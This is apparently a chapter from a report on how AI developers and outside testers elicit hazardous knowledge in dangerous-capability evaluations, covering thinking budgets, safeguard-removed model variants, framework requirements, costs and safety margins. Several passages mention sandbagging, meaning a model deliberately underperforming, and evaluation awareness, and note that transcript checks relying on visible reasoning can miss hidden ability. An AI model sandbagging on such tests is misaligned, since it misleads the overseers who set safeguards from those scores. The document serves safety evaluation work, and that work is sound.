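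The chapter accepts a less advanced method if it conclusively rules out the risk. A low WMDP score would hardly rule it out if the model was trained to think before answering and the test didn't allow that.

A typical user asks a question once at the default setting, while someone determined to misuse the model can choose maximum thinking and ask the same question 100 times. A test for misuse has to match the second case.

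Many developers also have their own safety frameworks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that had published one. Most of these frameworks set capability levels at which the company must add safeguards, so they depend on tests that can detect when a model has reached one of those levels.

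OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, treats capability elicitation as something the company still has to develop for some risks, including sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the document treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. It also provides for less resource-intensive "Scalable Evaluations" and less frequent, more rigorous "Deep Dives". In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to show how its practices fit the EU code and a California law, but kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation.

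Recall failures could cause problems for a two-stage system like this. If the company runs a rigorous test only when a cheap one gives a worrying result, and the cheap one allows little thinking, the model may fail to recall what it knows and never reach the second stage. The first test therefore needs good elicitation, even though it is meant to be cheap.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, defines its capability levels for models without additional safeguards, so a refusal can't show that a model is below a level. According to its *Frontier Safety* page, the company checks for these levels throughout a model's life, so later checks can use better elicitation methods that appear after release.

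Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, sets rules for what the company's risk reports must contain and for outside review, including what access reviewers get. That access matters because a reviewer who sees only final scores can't tell whether a low score came from the model or from the settings. Under an earlier version of the policy, from 2025, a model could keep the lower standard of safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, and poor elicitation makes that distance look larger than it is.

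A November 2025 framework text on METR's website (METR, 2025) states the aim most directly. It requires state-of-the-art elicitation to avoid underestimating a model, and adds "appropriate safety margins". The margins matter because no test can rule out a better prompt.

### What developers and outside testers have done

The settings that companies report vary widely. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared how seven companies used tools and repeated sampling in their dangerous-capability tests. Two gave details, two mentioned neither, and three reported no tests. Of the two that gave details, one counted a hacking challenge as solved if any of 30 attempts worked, while the other allowed 12 attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would have a 79% chance of solving the challenge within 30 attempts and a 46% chance within 12.

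More recent reports show some common practices, such as using high thinking effort and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. One such version is a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to follow instructions, including harmful ones.

| Model | Reported settings |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Biology tests with system-level classifiers off, with all biological safeguards removed, and with full production safeguards |
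| Claude Mythos 5.1 | A helpful-only version in a test of automated influence campaigns |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Dangerous-capability tests on several training snapshots, one of them helpful-only |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Five attempts at long virology tasks, and flexible token limits in hacking tests |
| Grok 4 Fast | Reasoning on for the VCT and WMDP biology, in a version without safeguards |
| Beam and 12 other open models | Highest reasoning effort, with up to about 65,000 tokens per reply |

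SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the outside test behind the GPT-6.2 Astra row. OpenAI supplied several variants of the same underlying model. One, which OpenAI has not released, had no biological safeguards in the model or in the system around it. This variant is the best for measuring knowledge because refusals can't lower its score.

SecureBio's results show how much a capability score can depend on which variant is tested. An early variant with the system's classifiers switched off rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards refused throughout. A capability score from the updated variant would have been close to zero regardless of what the model knew.

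Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, have a similar arrangement. They are the same underlying model, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while only approved organisations can use Mythos, so Mythos is better for testing hazardous knowledge. In at least one test of its predecessor, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a helpful-only version.

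*Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that companies should publish results both with and without safeguards. The results with safeguards are needed to judge whether the safeguards work, and the results without them to judge how much harm would follow if they failed.

Removing safeguards doesn't fix recall failures, however, and checks for hidden ability can miss them. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had another Claude model look for refusals and sandbagging in 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a commentary on the company's report, quotes this procedure and objects that it relies on the model revealing its intention in its visible thinking. The sample was large enough that, if 0.3% of transcripts plainly showed the behaviour, there was a 95% chance of including at least one. But a model that fails to recall a fact usually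 gives a confident wrong answer, and nothing in the transcript shows whether it has the fact but couldn't retrieve it or never learned it.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on elicitation for the assessment as a whole, for cybersecurity and for harmful manipulation. Each is short, with the next section beginning on the same page or the following one. The chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks has no elicitation section of its own and may rely on the general one. It does have a section on deliberate underperformance and evaluation awareness (a model recognising that it is being tested).

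Some newer tests depend less on recall. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, an exploratory OpenAI test in which a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 results from seven academics who had not yet shared them publicly, so a model can't have stored the outcomes. The model may still need to recall background facts to predict well, and with only 21 results, the test can detect only large effects of the settings.

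### Tests that the recall experiments suggest

High thinking effort was the only setting from the recall experiments that developers had clearly adopted by late 2026. The others rarely appear in published reports on tests of hazardous knowledge, although companies may use some of them internally.

| What to vary | Published use | Main cost | Who else could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High thinking effort | Common | Computation | Any user |
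| Thinking on and off, with the same scoring | Rare | Almost none | Any user of a hybrid model |
| Several thinking budgets | Some hacking tests, rarely knowledge tests | Computation | Any user who can set the budget |
| Several wordings | Rare | Expert checking | Any user |
| Related facts as context | Rare | Checking for leaked answers | Any user, more easily one with some expertise |
| Training aimed at recall | Rare | A training run and separate questions | Anyone who has the weights or can fine-tune the model |

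Computation is cheap for tests made up of short questions. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens. If it used 65,000 tokens on each of the 107 VCT questions, one run would cost about $280, and 15 answers per question would cost about $4,200. Two more runs, with budgets of 1,000 and 8,000 tokens per question, would add less than $40 in total, and a run with 500-token replies and no thinking would add about $2. A developer can easily afford this, as can many people who might misuse the model. Cost is a better excuse for limited testing on long practical tasks, where a single attempt can use far more tokens and expensive equipment.

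Running the test without thinking as well is worth the $2, even though that setting brings out less from the model. The gap between the two scores would show how sensitive the test is to thinking, which a single score can't show. It would also help readers interpret older results from models that had no thinking mode.

Testing several thinking budgets helps an evaluator decide when to stop, but the highest available setting should always be one of them. If accuracy is flat from one budget to the next, more thinking probably won't add much. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was an exception. Most of its gain on SimpleQA Verified came only at maximum effort, so an evaluator who stopped at the first flat stretch would have missed it.

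Rewording takes more human work. Four new versions of each VCT question would make 428 items, and an expert would need to check them all because a small change in a technical statement can make it false. If each check took 15 minutes, the total would be 107 hours. An evaluator could avoid most of this work by rewording only a random sample of questions to see whether the score changes. For large chat models, rewording may well have only a small effect.

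Related facts can come from the model or from an expert, and the source affects what the score means. If the model writes them in an earlier run, the evaluator adds no outside information, so a higher score shows that the model contained more knowledge than its first answers revealed. If an expert writes them, the score shows what a knowledgeable user could get from the model. In both cases, the evaluator has to remove facts that give the answer away, as Gekhman and colleagues did, and run a control with filler text of the same length.

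Training for recall is the most expensive option and the hardest for outsiders, who usually can't change the weights. The training questions must cover different facts from the test questions. The training may achieve little, because it barely helped on SimpleQA, and hazardous knowledge may be more like SimpleQA than like ordinary trivia. Training for recall still seems worth doing when the developer plans to release the model's weights, because anyone who downloads the model can train it.

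### How much elicitation is enough

Testing can't establish a model's true maximum score, because a new method might always raise it. Even if 50 prompts fail, a 51st might work. OpenAI acknowledges this when it describes elicitation as a lower bound. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly notes that a lack of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

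Trying many settings and reporting the best score also inflates the result. Suppose a model has a 45% chance of answering each of 107 questions correctly, whatever the prompt. The score from a single run then varies with a standard deviation of about 4.8 points. If an evaluator tries 20 prompts and reports the best result, the expected score is about 54%, so the model would appear to cross a 50% threshold through luck alone. Real tests have less of this noise because a model gets many questions nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Evaluators can avoid the problem by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting the score on another.

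Choosing the prompt on separate questions also makes the result more realistic because, unlike an evaluator, a user who needs the answers has no answer key to find out which prompt works best.

Heavy elicitation makes models harder to compare. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes an example from ARC Prize, whose ARC-AGI-3 test puts models in unfamiliar environments that they have to work out. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% with one harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99% with a new one. The test measures reasoning, not recall, so the gap doesn't show how much a harness would change scores on tests of hazardous knowledge. But a rival's score of 80% could be better or worse than Astra's, depending on which harness the rival used. Reporting two scores would solve most of this problem, one under common settings for comparing models and one under the best settings found for deciding on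 safeguards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* found that reports in 2025 were also weak at giving examples of test material, which makes it even harder for outsiders to work out why two scores differ.

Elicitation could go on endlessly, so evaluators usually aim to match what a realistic attacker could do. The EU code requires developers to do at least this, and Google DeepMind's definition of elicitation reflects the same idea. This standard gives evaluators a reason to leave out methods the attacker couldn't use. A person who uses a model through a website can raise the thinking setting, reword a question and paste in facts, but can't train the model or read its internal states. If the model's weights are public, an attacker can do all of these.

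A realistic attacker's effort is harder to estimate. A single novice may try a few prompts and give up. But if a thousand people try different prompts and one posts a method that works, the others can copy it, so the relevant effort is the whole group's. Attackers also have more time than evaluators. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, gave preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17, and users have had it ever since.

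A safety margin can allow for this difference. Let $S$ be the test score, $m$ the further gain an attacker might achieve, $e$ the sampling error and $T$ the threshold. A cautious developer would add safeguards when

$$S + m + e \ge T$$

Suppose $T$ is 50% and the developer tested a model on 107 questions without thinking. If $m$ is the 11 points that Gemini-2.5-Flash gained from thinking on EntityQuestions, and the sampling error $e$ is 9 points, the developer should add safeguards at any score of 30% or more. Testing with thinking on would remove most of $m$, so a model could score up to about 40% before needing safeguards. Thorough elicitation therefore also helps developers avoid needless safeguards. Halving $e$ would take four times as many questions.

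The right value of $m$ for hazardous knowledge is unknown, because nobody has published results from the same tests using several of these methods on one model. OpenAI's approach to GPT-5 suggests starting with models near a risk threshold. GPT-5 was close to the company's "High" threshold for biology, so OpenAI also tested the pro version, which uses extra computation in parallel. This approach makes sense when the first score is reasonably reliable, but if the first test allowed no thinking, a model could be near the threshold without anyone noticing.
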